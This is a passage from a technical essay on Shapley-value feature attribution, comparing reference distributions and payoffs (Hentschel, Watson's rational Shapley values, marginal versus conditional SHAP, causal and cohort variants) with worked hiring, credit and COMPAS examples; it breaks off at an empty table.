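The method needs cases with predictions close to the average. The hiring model has none, since every applicant scores 0 or 1, equally far from the average of 0.5. The sliding window would select an even mix of accepted and rejected applicants, with a mean of exactly 0.5.

The explanation would then depend on which tied applicants are chosen. As shown earlier, mixes with the same mean of 0.5 give the man who lifts well different attributions depending on whether their rejected applicants are men or women.

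Hentschel recommends reporting the number of reference cases and their average prediction. Here that average would be neutral, although no reference case has a neutral prediction. Reporting the range of their predictions as well would reveal the problem.

### What "canonical" assumes

Hentschel calls his reference distribution canonical because the average prediction is what one would expect without knowing anything about the case. This makes the distribution a sensible default for asking why a prediction differs from the average, but it does not show that people usually ask this question.

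The definition of the neutral value is not settled. The companion paper defines it more generally as the best single prediction for the task, which is the average if errors are squared and the median if they are absolute. For classifiers, the paper on Shapley values averages the model's scores, while *Canonical Integrated Gradients* starts from the overall probability of each class. If a model gives two cases probabilities of 0.5 and 0.98, the average probability is 0.74, but averaging the underlying scores and converting the result back to a probability gives about 0.88.

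The average prediction can be the wrong foil for explaining a decision. Merrick and Taly's Lending Club model rejected most applicants, probably including many whose predicted risk was near the average of 0.14. Comparing the rejected borrower with these near-average applicants explains why the borrower's predicted risk was 0.28 instead of 0.14, but not why the borrower was rejected instead of accepted.

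In the appendix, Hentschel handles such cases by moving the band. The analyst selects cases near the decision threshold to explain why a model accepted or rejected someone, and selects images with nearly equal scores for two digits to explain why it chose one over the other. The same algorithm can therefore be used for several questions once the analyst has chosen a foil.

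## Choosing the reference by the user's decision

Hentschel's method leaves the choice of foil to the analyst. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) instead derives the comparison from a decision the user has to make. A patient choosing between diets and one choosing between drugs may need different comparisons, even if a model makes the same prediction for both.

### Pragmatism and relativism

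Watson calls this view pragmatism. A pragmatist thinks that the best explanation of a prediction depends on who is asking and why, but that some explanations are better than others once those facts are settled. Watson contrasts this with objectivism, the view that one explanation is best for everyone, and relativism, the view that an explanation is good only to those who accept it.

Philosophers of science have long disputed how much an audience's interests affect what counts as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes two claims. The harmless one is that different audiences may want different things explained, such as the photoelectric effect or the bending of starlight near the sun. The stronger one is that, even after someone has fully specified what needs explaining, the audience's interests still affect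 whether a given answer explains it. Bas van Fraassen's 1980 pragmatic theory seems to make the stronger claim. Kitcher and Salmon objected that such a theory needs constraints on what counts as relevant, because otherwise "anything goes".

In feature attribution, the user's interests only affect which question to ask. Once the model, the input, the reference distribution and the payoff are fixed, the Shapley formula gives every user the same numbers.

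*Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, gives an example in which two true answers differ in usefulness. A house with a thatched roof catches fire during a drought, and both the thatch and the drought were necessary for the fire. Citing either cause is equally informative about how the fire started. But hearing about the thatch is more useful to Bob, who is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof.

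### The relevant subspace

Watson describes a comparison by its relevant subspace, which has three parts:

- **The contrasting outcomes:** the prediction to explain and the outcomes to set against it.
- **The features held fixed:** those on which the reference inputs must match the explained input.
- **The distribution of the rest:** how the remaining features vary, which also involves the choice between marginal, conditional and causal payoffs.

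With the marginal payoff, these parts determine a reference distribution. As before, it includes only cases with a contrasting outcome, but these must now also match the explained input on the fixed features. In the hiring example, if we hold "male" fixed, we compare the applicant with rejected men rather than with all rejected applicants. If we hold "good lifter" fixed, there is nobody to compare him with, because no rejected applicant in the pool lifts well. The question "why him rather than a rejected good lifter?" makes sense, but the data contain no reference inputs for it.

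### The algorithm and the fifth axiom

To choose between subspaces, Watson uses decision theory. The user has some possible actions $a$, some hypotheses $h$ about the world, a probability for each hypothesis, and a utility $u(a, h)$ for taking each action if each hypothesis is true. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Propose several candidate subspaces.
2. For each candidate $z$, compute the attributions $\phi_z$.
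3. Update the user's probabilities in light of those attributions, and find the expected utility of the best action.
4. Keep the candidate for which this expected utility is highest.

The quantity that decides the matter is the reward

$$r(z) = \max_a \sum_h p(h \mid \phi_z)\, u(a, h).$$

Watson adds a fifth axiom, rationality, to the four that define the Shapley value. This axiom requires the attributions to come from a subspace with the highest reward for the user. Watson's theorem states that rational Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy all five axioms.

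The proof assumes that the relevant subspace is correctly specified and not empty. Most of the result then follows from Shapley's original theorem, which determines the attributions once the payoff is given. The new axiom selects the payoff, but any errors in the candidates, probabilities or utilities carry over into that selection. The axiom also cannot distinguish between two candidates with equal rewards, so uniqueness requires a tie-breaking rule.

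### Three worked cases

Watson's first experiment uses data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The user is considering a lawsuit over racial bias. Suing has a utility of 5 if the tool is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing has a utility of 0 either way. Watson compares 264 high-risk defendants with 356 lower-risk ones. This comparison widens the gap between racial groups in the attribution of race, with a t-statistic of 3.874, which is too large to be explained by chance.

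Comparing high-risk defendants only with lower-risk ones increases the total to be divided among the features, as in the Lending Club example, so the gap can widen even if race matters no more relative to the other features. Reporting race's share of that total would help to show whether its relative importance also changed.

The second experiment concerns diabetes. Two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical inputs but receive different explanations.

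| Feature | One patient | The other patient |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 94.9 | 42.6 |
| Blood pressure | 29.2 | 66.9 |

Body mass index has over three times the attribution of blood pressure for one patient, and blood pressure ranks higher for the other. The model and the inputs are the same, so the difference comes entirely from what each patient is compared with. Neither column is the true explanation of the prediction, and a doctor could reasonably show both patients both columns.

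In the third, Ruth applies for credit from a German bank. Watson compares her with 189 borderline applicants, whose predictions lie near the threshold of 0.74. Her age receives an attribution of −0.168, the duration of the loan −0.115 and the amount +0.061. Age has the largest attribution, but Ruth can change only the loan's duration and amount. If the subspace held age fixed, age would receive an attribution of zero and the comparison would concentrate on features she might change.

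These cases show that the method can produce different explanations for different goals. But Bert, Ernie and Ruth are invented users with invented utilities, so the cases cannot show that real people would make better decisions.

### A reward that grows with conviction

The reward in step 3 uses the probabilities that the user holds after seeing the attributions. A comparison can therefore get the highest reward by strengthening a belief that would benefit the user if it were true, even if it is false.

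With the COMPAS utilities, for example, suing has an expected utility of $5p - (1 - p) = 6p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the tool is biased. The user should sue if $p$ is above 1/6, and the reward then increases as the user becomes more convinced of bias. The company that sells the tool might have the opposite utilities, in which case it would use the same algorithm, candidates and data but keep the comparison that made bias seem least likely.

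The problem remains even when the user has no stake in the answer. If the user gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is the larger of $p$ and $1 - p$, so the algorithm keeps whichever comparison produces the most certainty.

Suppose a potential plaintiff starts with $p = 0.4$ and has two candidate comparisons. Comparison A will change $p$ to 0.9 with probability 1/6, and otherwise to 0.3. Comparison B will change it to 0.7 or 0.1 with equal probability. Both are unbiased, since the expected value of $p$ after either comparison is 0.4. The algorithm computes both and keeps one.

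| $p$ after A | $p$ after B | Reward of A | Reward of B | Comparison kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | A |

Only a result of 0.1 from comparison B would stop the plaintiff from suing, and the algorithm always discards that result. So the plaintiff sues in every row, and the expected utility judged from the start is 6 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.4, the same as with no explanation. Yet the comparisons the algorithm keeps have rewards as high as 4.4.

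Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives a starker example of what can happen when someone values evidence by the beliefs it produces. A number from 1 to 4 is chosen at random, and you can bet on whether it is odd or even, winning 4 if you are right and losing 6 if you are wrong. Before betting, you learn that the number is one of three. If it is 1, for instance, you learn that it is 4, 1 or 2. Two of these are even, so a bet on "even" now has an expected value of 2/3. But the evidence always makes the wrong bet look better, so you lose 6 every time you follow it.

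Pettigrew's example depends on an unusual kind of evidence, in which the possible reports overlap and you ignore what receiving one rather than another means. A user who sees only the winning comparison can make a similar mistake by ignoring that it was selected. Harding and colleagues model a listener who avoids this mistake by also asking why the speaker chose one statement over another. A plaintiff who knew how the algorithm worked would likewise discount its output.

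### Judging the question before its answer

The natural repair is to choose a comparison by how much it can be expected to help before anyone sees its result. The value of a question is then the average expected utility after its possible answers, minus the expected utility of acting without it:

$$V(z) = \sum_{\phi} p(\phi_z = \phi) \max_a \sum_h p(h \mid \phi_z = \phi)\, u(a,h) \;-\; \max_a \sum_h p(h)\, u(a,h).$$

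In the plaintiff's case, comparison A has a value of zero because none of its possible results would change the decision. Comparison B gives an expected utility of ½(3.2) + ½(0) = 1.6, so its value is 0.2. The plaintiff should choose B in advance and accept its result. Unlike Watson's reward, this measure assigns value to a result that prevents a mistake.

The measure rests on a theorem that Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, though it is better known from I. J. Good's 1967 paper. As Pettigrew presents it, free evidence never lowers expected utility when the evidence is true, exactly one of the possible reports applies in each situation, and the person updates correctly. The evidence raises expected utility if there is some chance it will make the original choice look inferior.

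The theorem also implies that an ideal plaintiff who updated on both A and B would do at least as well as one who saw only B. The case for showing only one comparison therefore rests on limited time and attention. Harding and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the effort of producing and understanding each explanation from its benefit.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, develop a similar approach for evaluating explanations in general. They value an explanation by how much it is expected to improve decisions, and prove that it brings no improvement for an ideal agent who already has the features and the prediction. The explanation is calculated from those two things, so it adds no information about the case. It can only help people who would otherwise fail to make full use of the features and the prediction.

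That result assumes the method of explanation is fixed and known. Watson's plaintiff does not know how the model works, so an attribution may reveal something about it. Ruth might want to know whether she is likely to repay. The result is more of a warning for her, because the explanation adds nothing to what her application already contains.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed experiments with real people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. In two sets of product reviews, none of four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Step 3 of Watson's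 algorithm relies on users updating correctly on attributions, which these results give little reason to expect.

Harding and colleagues use a third standard, scoring an explanation by how much better the listener does in the actual situation. If the tool is not biased and an explanation leads someone to sue, the explanation scores −1, however convinced the plaintiff is. This is the right test after the fact, but applying it requires knowing the truth, which a person asking for an explanation usually doesn't know.

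### Gaming and disclosure

Watson anticipates the objection that the method encourages confirmation bias, and replies in part that transparency deters people from gaming it, because everyone can see which subspace, beliefs and utilities produced the result.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give reasons to doubt that this is enough. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under a criterion fixed independently of the result. In one example, a lender says that it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, but the best of these changes the applicant's gender. The lender looks through the options, switches to a standard distance measure, and can then truthfully report that an explanation without gender ranks first.

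An auditor may not notice that a provider is choosing explanations by an undisclosed rule. In a test on census data, a provider claimed only to minimise the number of changes but secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases showed no discrepancy, but eight of the first hundred did. Even with the complete code, an auditor cannot tell which alternatives a provider tried and left out, so Hinns and colleagues recommend setting the rules in advance.

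They studied counterfactual explanations, but a reference distribution offers the same freedom. A rational Shapley explanation would satisfy their definition because it always ranks first by its own stated criterion, but that criterion depends on the result. For attributions, a better safeguard is to record the candidate subspaces and the chosen one before computing anything, or to report the attributions for all the candidates.

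Choosing the reference in advance limits people's ability to pick one for the results it gives, but they can still choose a question whose answer is already obvious, as the employer does by comparing hired men with rejected men. That question has no value to someone investigating discrimination, so it matters whose decision the calculation uses.

### How much do users know about their own utilities?

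The plaintiff's problem has only two actions and two hypotheses, but the algorithm still needs four utilities and an initial probability of bias. To update that probability, it also needs the likelihood of each possible attribution if the tool is biased and if it is not. Few users could supply these likelihoods, and judging questions in advance requires them too.

Research on recourse suggests that even the utilities are rarely available. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) observes that most methods assume complete knowledge of what each change would cost a person, but in practice this knowledge is incomplete. According to *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), people find it hard to state their preferences as numbers.

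Watson therefore also allows an informal version, in which the user's ranking of the candidates by usefulness replaces the numerical expected utilities. This version is much easier to apply, but the user has to weigh the probabilities and stakes without help.

A ranking of the possible outcomes would not be enough. The plaintiff prefers winning to not suing, and not suing to losing, whether losing has a utility of −1 or −20. But the probability of bias needed to justify suing is 1/6 in the first case and 4/5 in the second.

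Rankings of difficulty can sometimes be converted into approximate numbers. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) asks people which of two complete sets of changes would be easier, then uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each feature is to change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) asks people to mark the features they cannot change and then rank or score the rest by difficulty. It asks before showing any recommendation, whereas most earlier work on personalised recourse asked for feedback afterwards.

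Watson's informal version would also improve if users ranked the questions before seeing the attributions, because they would have to consider which answer would be useful. If they rank the questions afterwards, they can choose the result they like most, as the numerical algorithm does.

In its discussion of references, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) cites Watson for the view that the best reference follows an interventional distribution, which requires knowledge of the causal structure. The passage does not mention the decision rule based on the user's expected utility.

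## What the SHAP variants assume and which questions they answer

A Shapley calculation requires choosing both whom to compare a case with and how to fill in the absent features. Many users leave the second choice to their software, but each way of filling in the features answers a different question about the same prediction.

### Four explanations of one hire

Merrick and Taly compare four published methods on the hiring example, where the explained applicant $x$ is a man who lifts well. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional payoff. If $R$ is a random applicant from the pool $P$, and $R_S = x_S$ means that $R$ matches $x$ on every feature in the coalition $S$, then

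$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P}\bigl[f(R) \mid R_S = x_S\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P}\bigl[f(R)\bigr].$$

The implicit question is how our best estimate of the prediction changes as we learn the applicant's features. The best-known problem with this payoff is that it can credit features the model ignores.

KernelSHAP, a general-purpose algorithm in the SHAP library, uses the marginal payoff with the whole pool as the reference distribution. It answers the question of why the model scored this applicant differently from the applicants in the data. The composite inputs it creates may be impossible, and many of the comparisons may be irrelevant to the person asking.

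QII, short for "quantitative input influence", also uses the marginal payoff but draws each feature separately, so the reference distribution is

$$P_{\text{ind}}(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} P(R_i = r_i).$$

This compares the applicant with imaginary people who have common feature values in arbitrary combinations, so even the reference inputs may never occur. In the hiring example, 10% of applicants are women and 50% lift well, so a woman who lifts well has a probability of 0.05 under $P_{\text{ind}}$, even though no woman in the pool does.

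The fourth method is IME, an early proposal by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. In Merrick and Taly's reading, it gives every possible input the same weight, however rare it is in the data. The question it answers is therefore why the prediction differs from the model's average over all those inputs.

The table gives the attributions as pairs (male, lifter), with the mean reference prediction for the stricter model in the last column. All values are exact.

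| Payoff | Method | Model that hires all men | Model that hires only men who lift well | Mean reference prediction, stricter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | SHAP as defined in 2017 | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.028, 0.472) | 0.50 |
| Marginal, whole pool | KernelSHAP | (0.10, 0) | (0.050, 0.450) | 0.50 |
| Marginal, independent draws | QII | (0.10, 0) | (0.075, 0.475) | 0.45 |
| Marginal, uniform draws | IME | (0.50, 0) | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.25 |

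The third-row value for the stricter model follows from the mean reference prediction, which is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With only "male" present, the expected score is 0.5, so the payoff is 0.05. With only "good lifter" present, the expected score is 0.9, so the payoff is 0.45. The full coalition has a payoff of 0.55. "Male" therefore receives ½(0.05) + ½(0.55 − 0.45) = 0.075.

Merrick and Taly point out that the equal split in the first row would be misleading in a fairness review, since that model's decision depends on sex alone. Lifting gets zero attribution in the other three rows, as Proposition 2 guarantees.

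For the stricter model, only uniform draws split the credit evenly. Merrick and Taly regard the uneven splits as artefacts of the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, see nothing wrong with them, because they think a value further from its average contributes more to a prediction's departure from the average.

### A capital gain that the person never had

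Uniform draws produce the most intuitive row in the table, but they work badly on real data. Merrick and Taly trained a model on the Adult Income dataset to estimate the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained the model's surprisingly low prediction of about 0.06 for someone with many years of education.

| Reference distribution | Mean reference prediction | Relationship | Capital gain | Education | Marital status | Age |
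|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Independent draws | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| Uniform draws | 0.82 | 0.01 | −0.79 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

This person had no capital gain, like more than 90% of the people in the dataset. Uniform draws almost never produce a value of exactly zero, so nearly all the reference inputs had capital gains, and the model gave them a mean prediction of 0.82. The attribution of −0.79 correctly explains why this person scored lower than the reference inputs, but few people would ask for that comparison. With the whole dataset as the reference, marital status has the largest attribution.

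The choice of reference distribution does not always change the main result. For a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals, temperature had by far the largest attribution with all three distributions: 47 rentals with the whole dataset, 50 with independent draws and 60 with uniform draws.

### Filling in from causes

The causal payoff replaces each absent feature with the value it would take if someone set the present features by an intervention in the world. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks such an intervention,

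$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\bigr].$$

The question is how the prediction would change if the person's circumstances changed, including any resulting changes in other features. Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed Shapley values for this question in 2020.

The calculation needs a causal model of the features. Suppose that being male affects how well applicants lift, that lifting has no effect on sex, and that nothing else affects both. Setting "male" then makes the probability of being a good lifter 5/9, the frequency among men, while setting "good lifter" leaves the share of men at 0.9. For the stricter model, the attributions are 0.078 for being male and 0.422 for lifting. For the model that hires all men, they are 0.10 and 0.

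A feature that the model ignores can still receive a nonzero attribution if it affects one that the model uses. If a third model hired every good lifter regardless of sex, the same causal assumptions would give "male" an attribution of 0.028. This is reasonable if the question covers indirect effects, but misleading if the reader thinks the model uses the applicant's sex directly.

The main weakness is that the answer depends on causal assumptions that the data usually cannot confirm. For example, if a third factor caused the association between sex and lifting, and neither affected the other, intervening on one would leave the other unchanged. The causal payoff would then equal the marginal payoff for both models in the table.

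The word "interventional" is also confusing because SHAP software uses it for the marginal payoff, whereas *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* uses it for fill-ins that follow the causal structure of the data. The marginal payoff changes the model's inputs directly, as if someone had edited the application form, while the causal payoff changes the applicant's circumstances before anyone fills in the form.

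### Filling in from similar cases

Cohort Shapley, which Masayoshi Mase, Art Owen and Benjamin Seiler proposed in 2019, uses only recorded cases. For each coalition $S$, it forms a cohort $C_S$ of the cases that are similar to $x$ on every feature in $S$, and averages their predictions:

$$v_{\text{cohort}}(S) = \frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{j \in C_S} f(x^{(j)}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x^{(j)}).$$

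Here $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$th of $n$ cases. The question is how the average prediction changes as we narrow the dataset to people similar to this one. We never run the model on a composite input, but a feature the model ignores can still receive credit, because narrowing the dataset on one feature also changes the distribution of the others. If "similar" means "identical", this payoff gives the same results as the conditional payoff in the hiring example.

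The definition of similarity can strongly affect the attributions, as Sundararajan and Najmi show for conditional payoffs calculated directly from data. If no other case shares any of $x$'s exact values, every cohort except the one for the empty coalition contains only $x$. The first feature to join then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and later features get nothing. Since each feature is equally likely to be first, all features receive the same attribution, regardless of the model.

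Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features. On the original data, the conditional payoff gave credit to the seven unused features too. After they added a tiny amount of noise, all ten features had identical attributions. Counting patients as matches if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations helped, but the two widths gave different attributions, and the data gave no basis for choosing between them.

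### True to the model or true to the data?

The most persistent dispute is over whether to use the marginal or the conditional payoff. It began when Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional payoff but, because this was hard to compute, approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that the features were independent. Other researchers then tried to estimate the conditional payoff more accurately.

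Janzing and colleagues argue that these improvements made SHAP worse, because the approximation was already the right quantity. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The true features may affect each other, but the model's output depends only on the numbers. To find the effect of one number, we change it and leave the others alone, which gives the marginal payoff. This requires no knowledge of how the true features affect each other.

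Sundararajan and Najmi add that the conditional payoff can produce attributions with the wrong sign. Suppose a model computes $100a + b$, and the inputs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common. Raising $b$ always raises the output. Yet the conditional attribution of $b$ is about +16.1 for (1,0) and −7.9 for (1,1), because $a = 0$ is more likely when $b = 1$. The marginal attributions are −0.67 for (1,0) and +0.33 for (1,1), so their signs match the effect of $b$ in the model.

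Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional payoff in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* because the marginal payoff runs models on unrealistic composite inputs, on which nobody has trained or tested them. They generated data with 20 features that normally move together, along with outliers whose first five features break the pattern. An outlier detector classified every case correctly, so explanations of the outliers should give those five features the largest attributions. With the marginal payoff, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so when the data contained little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional payoff produced far fewer errors.

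Outlier detection is close to the hardest possible task for the marginal payoff, because mixing features from two normal cases often breaks the usual pattern and produces outliers, which the detector flags. The result is a strong reason to avoid the marginal payoff for outlier detectors, but a weaker one for models whose output changes smoothly between realistic and unrealistic inputs.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the overall attribution for sex under the marginal payoff fell to zero in the new version. The conditional payoff gave similar attributions for both versions. They conclude that the marginal payoff can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature.

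The disagreement is mainly about whether the second network still "depends" on sex. The marginal payoff correctly shows that editing the entry for sex would change nothing, which matters to someone checking whether the model uses that entry. But a regulator may care more about whether decisions vary with sex through related features, such as marital status. The conditional payoff can detect such patterns, but it gives identical explanations for any two models that give the same outputs on all realistic inputs, so it cannot distinguish direct use of sex from the use of a proxy. An investigator who needs to answer both questions should calculate both payoffs.

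In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional payoffs depends on the application. In one of their two tests, they used a bank's model for predicting loan defaults and changed up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, in order of their attributions. The predicted risk fell much faster when the attributions came from the marginal payoff than when they came from the conditional payoff.

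The marginal payoff had an advantage in this test because the model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are a linear function of the features. Each marginal attribution is then $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the average. This is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the applicant's value moves to the average, so the ordering was bound to do well.

Their other test, on biological discovery, used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions found more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal attributions. Conditional attributions help here because they can give credit to features the model doesn't use, and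 a gene that the model left out may be the real cause.

Changing the model can also provide this benefit. Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features, so marginal attributions spread the credit among those features too. Researchers who want to learn about the world may therefore do better to choose a suitable model before they adjust the explanation.

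The conditional payoff also depends on which features an analyst includes in the explanation. In the same paper, a linear model predicted mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When the analysts added body mass index to the explanation, the index received credit even though the model did not use it, and the importance of the other features fell. A bank could therefore change an explanation without changing its model, its data or the applicant.

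Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, are more pessimistic about both payoffs. The conditional payoff requires an extra model of how the features are related, and the marginal payoff relies on predictions for inputs outside the training data. Chen and colleagues reply that having two payoffs is not in itself a flaw, because each is meaningful in the right context.

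Watson reaches a similar conclusion on pragmatist grounds, arguing that the payoffs answer different questions, so none is best for every user. This resolves much of the dispute but leaves Kumar and colleagues' practical objections standing. A lender who has chosen the marginal payoff for good reasons may still get an attribution that depends on an arbitrary prediction for an applicant who could not exist.

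### Whom to compare with and how to fill in

A SHAP explanation involves two separate choices, which group of reference cases to use and how the payoff uses that group to fill in absent features. "Accepted applicants" is an option for the first choice and "conditional" is an option for the second, though people often treat them as alternatives to each other.

A linear example separates the two. Suppose a model's score equals an applicant's income and ignores savings. Both are in standardised units, and the explained applicant has a value of 0 for each. The averages for income and savings are 1 and 1 among all applicants, and 3 and 2 among homeowners. Within each group, both features are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If $d_i$ is the applicant's value minus the group average and $\rho$ is the correlation, the conditional payoff for a linear model with two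 such features gives

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 d_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 d_1 - \beta_1 d_2),$$

and the same formula with the features swapped gives $\phi_2$. The marginal payoff gives only the first term, $\beta_1 d_1$.

| Reference group | Marginal attributions (income, savings) | Conditional attributions (income, savings) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | (−1, 0) | (−0.7, −0.3) | −1 |
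| Homeowners | (−3, 0) | (−2.4, −0.6) | −3 |

Changing the reference group changes the total to be explained, whereas changing the payoff redistributes the same total among correlated features. As the correlation approaches 1, the share given to a feature the model ignores can reach half. In an example from the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues, such a feature receives as much credit as the correlated feature the model uses.

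The conditional payoff does not work with every reference group. If the hired man is compared with rejected applicants, the payoff for "good lifter" should be an average over rejected applicants who lift well, but it cannot be computed because there are none. Selecting reference cases by their output often removes those that resemble the explained case, which the conditional payoff requires.

### Ruling out impossible fill-ins

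A third option is to keep the chosen group and payoff but exclude composites that break known rules. RelShap, the method that requires an applicant's age and life stage to match, takes these rules from the structure of a database. Lee and colleagues describe it as a layer an analyst can add to any of the usual ways of filling in features.

One test compared KernelSHAP, an estimate of the conditional payoff, and RelShap on an artificial model that returns 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else. The model also adds an arbitrary amount whenever age and life stage do not match, which never happens in the data. An explanation should therefore rank age first. KernelSHAP created mismatches in 31.8% of its coalitions and ranked life stage first more often as the arbitrary amount grew. The conditional payoff estimate was imperfect, so it still created mismatches in 4.8% of coalitions. RelShap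 created none and always ranked age first.

The test assumes the worst about the model's behaviour on impossible inputs, so it doesn't show how often explanations go wrong in practice, only that they can. Impossible inputs are common, though. On benchmark datasets, ordinary estimation methods broke at least one dependency between features in 64–74% of coalitions on average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small dataset can suggest false rules, which would distort the explanations. They also acknowledge that they have not tested whether people find the results more useful.

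### Importance as a guarantee

Another objection, from Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, is that SHAP can give no credit to the only feature that matters for a prediction. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) illustrates this with a model that has two yes/no features. The table shows one version of the model, with the single-reference attributions for the input (1,1).

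| Reference input | Prediction | Attributions for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −0.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| (0,1) | 1.5 | (−0.5, 0) |
| (1,0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| (1,1) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| **Mean** | 0.75 | **(0, 0.25)** |

When the first feature is 1, the prediction is 1 regardless of the second feature. Yet the second feature receives all the credit. Because the features are independent and every input is equally likely, the conditional and marginal payoffs agree, so the objection applies whichever payoff is the right one to use.

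Changing the reference would answer part of the objection. The first feature's attribution is zero because it averages 0.5 and −0.5, and comparing with (0,0) alone removes this cancellation. But the second feature still has the larger attribution, because changing it in the input (0,0) raises the prediction from −0.5 to 1.5. Only a comparison with (0,1) attributes the whole difference to the first feature. Marques-Silva and colleagues also reject the use of single reference inputs.

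They propose a payoff based on guarantees:

$$v_{\text{suf}}(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every input that matches } x \text{ on } S \text{ gets the same prediction as } x, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For numerical predictions, the user can set how close two predictions must be to count as "the same". In the example, fixing the first feature guarantees the prediction and fixing the second does not, so the attributions are (1, 0). For the hired man, the attributions are (1, 0) under the model that hires all men and (0.5, 0.5) under the stricter one.

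These scores are a sensible way to identify which features guarantee a prediction. But they have no foil and always add up to 1, so they cannot show why one applicant's estimated risk was 0.28 when others averaged 0.05. They also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the estimated risk.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the feature rankings from their method with those from the SHAP library on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, average agreement ranged from 0.84 for the iris dataset to 0 for the digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests, but this assumes that importance means guaranteeing the prediction. For a reader who wants a comparison with other cases, the low agreement shows only that the two scores measure different things. Their software also checks each guarantee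 only against a sample of inputs, so it can miss exceptions outside the sample.

### What the SHAP library does by default

The library's KernelSHAP uses the marginal payoff with the background data the user supplies. Merrick and Taly found that it displayed a warning for more than 100 reference inputs, which encourages people to use a small sample or a k-means summary.

For models built from decision trees, the library's `TreeExplainer` uses the marginal payoff if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it uses a "path-dependent" method that relies on the training counts stored in each tree. Where a tree tests an absent feature, this method follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that took it.

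The path-dependent method is neither marginal nor conditional, and it can give different results for two trees that implement the same rule. Suppose two trees implement the rule of hiring only men who lift well, with counts from ten applicants in the proportions of the hiring example. One tree splits on sex first and the other on lifting first.

| Features present | Expected score, sex first | Expected score, lifting first |
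|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Male | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Good lifter | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attributions (male, lifter)** | **(0.078, 0.422)** | **(0, 0.5)** |

The two trees give every possible applicant the same score, but "male" receives credit in only one of them. In each tree, the feature that comes first receives more credit than it does with the marginal payoff, which gives (0.05, 0.45) for both. Frye and colleagues saw the same tendency in a model of drug use, where the tree method's results roughly followed the marginal ones but gave extra credit to the most predictive feature.

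Leaving out one argument in the code can therefore change both the payoff and the reference. It also prevents the user from choosing a foil, because the stored counts describe the whole training set and cannot be restricted to accepted applicants.

### Choosing by question or by default

Someone who starts from a question can make the two choices in order: first the reference cases, then the payoff.

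| Question | Reference cases | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
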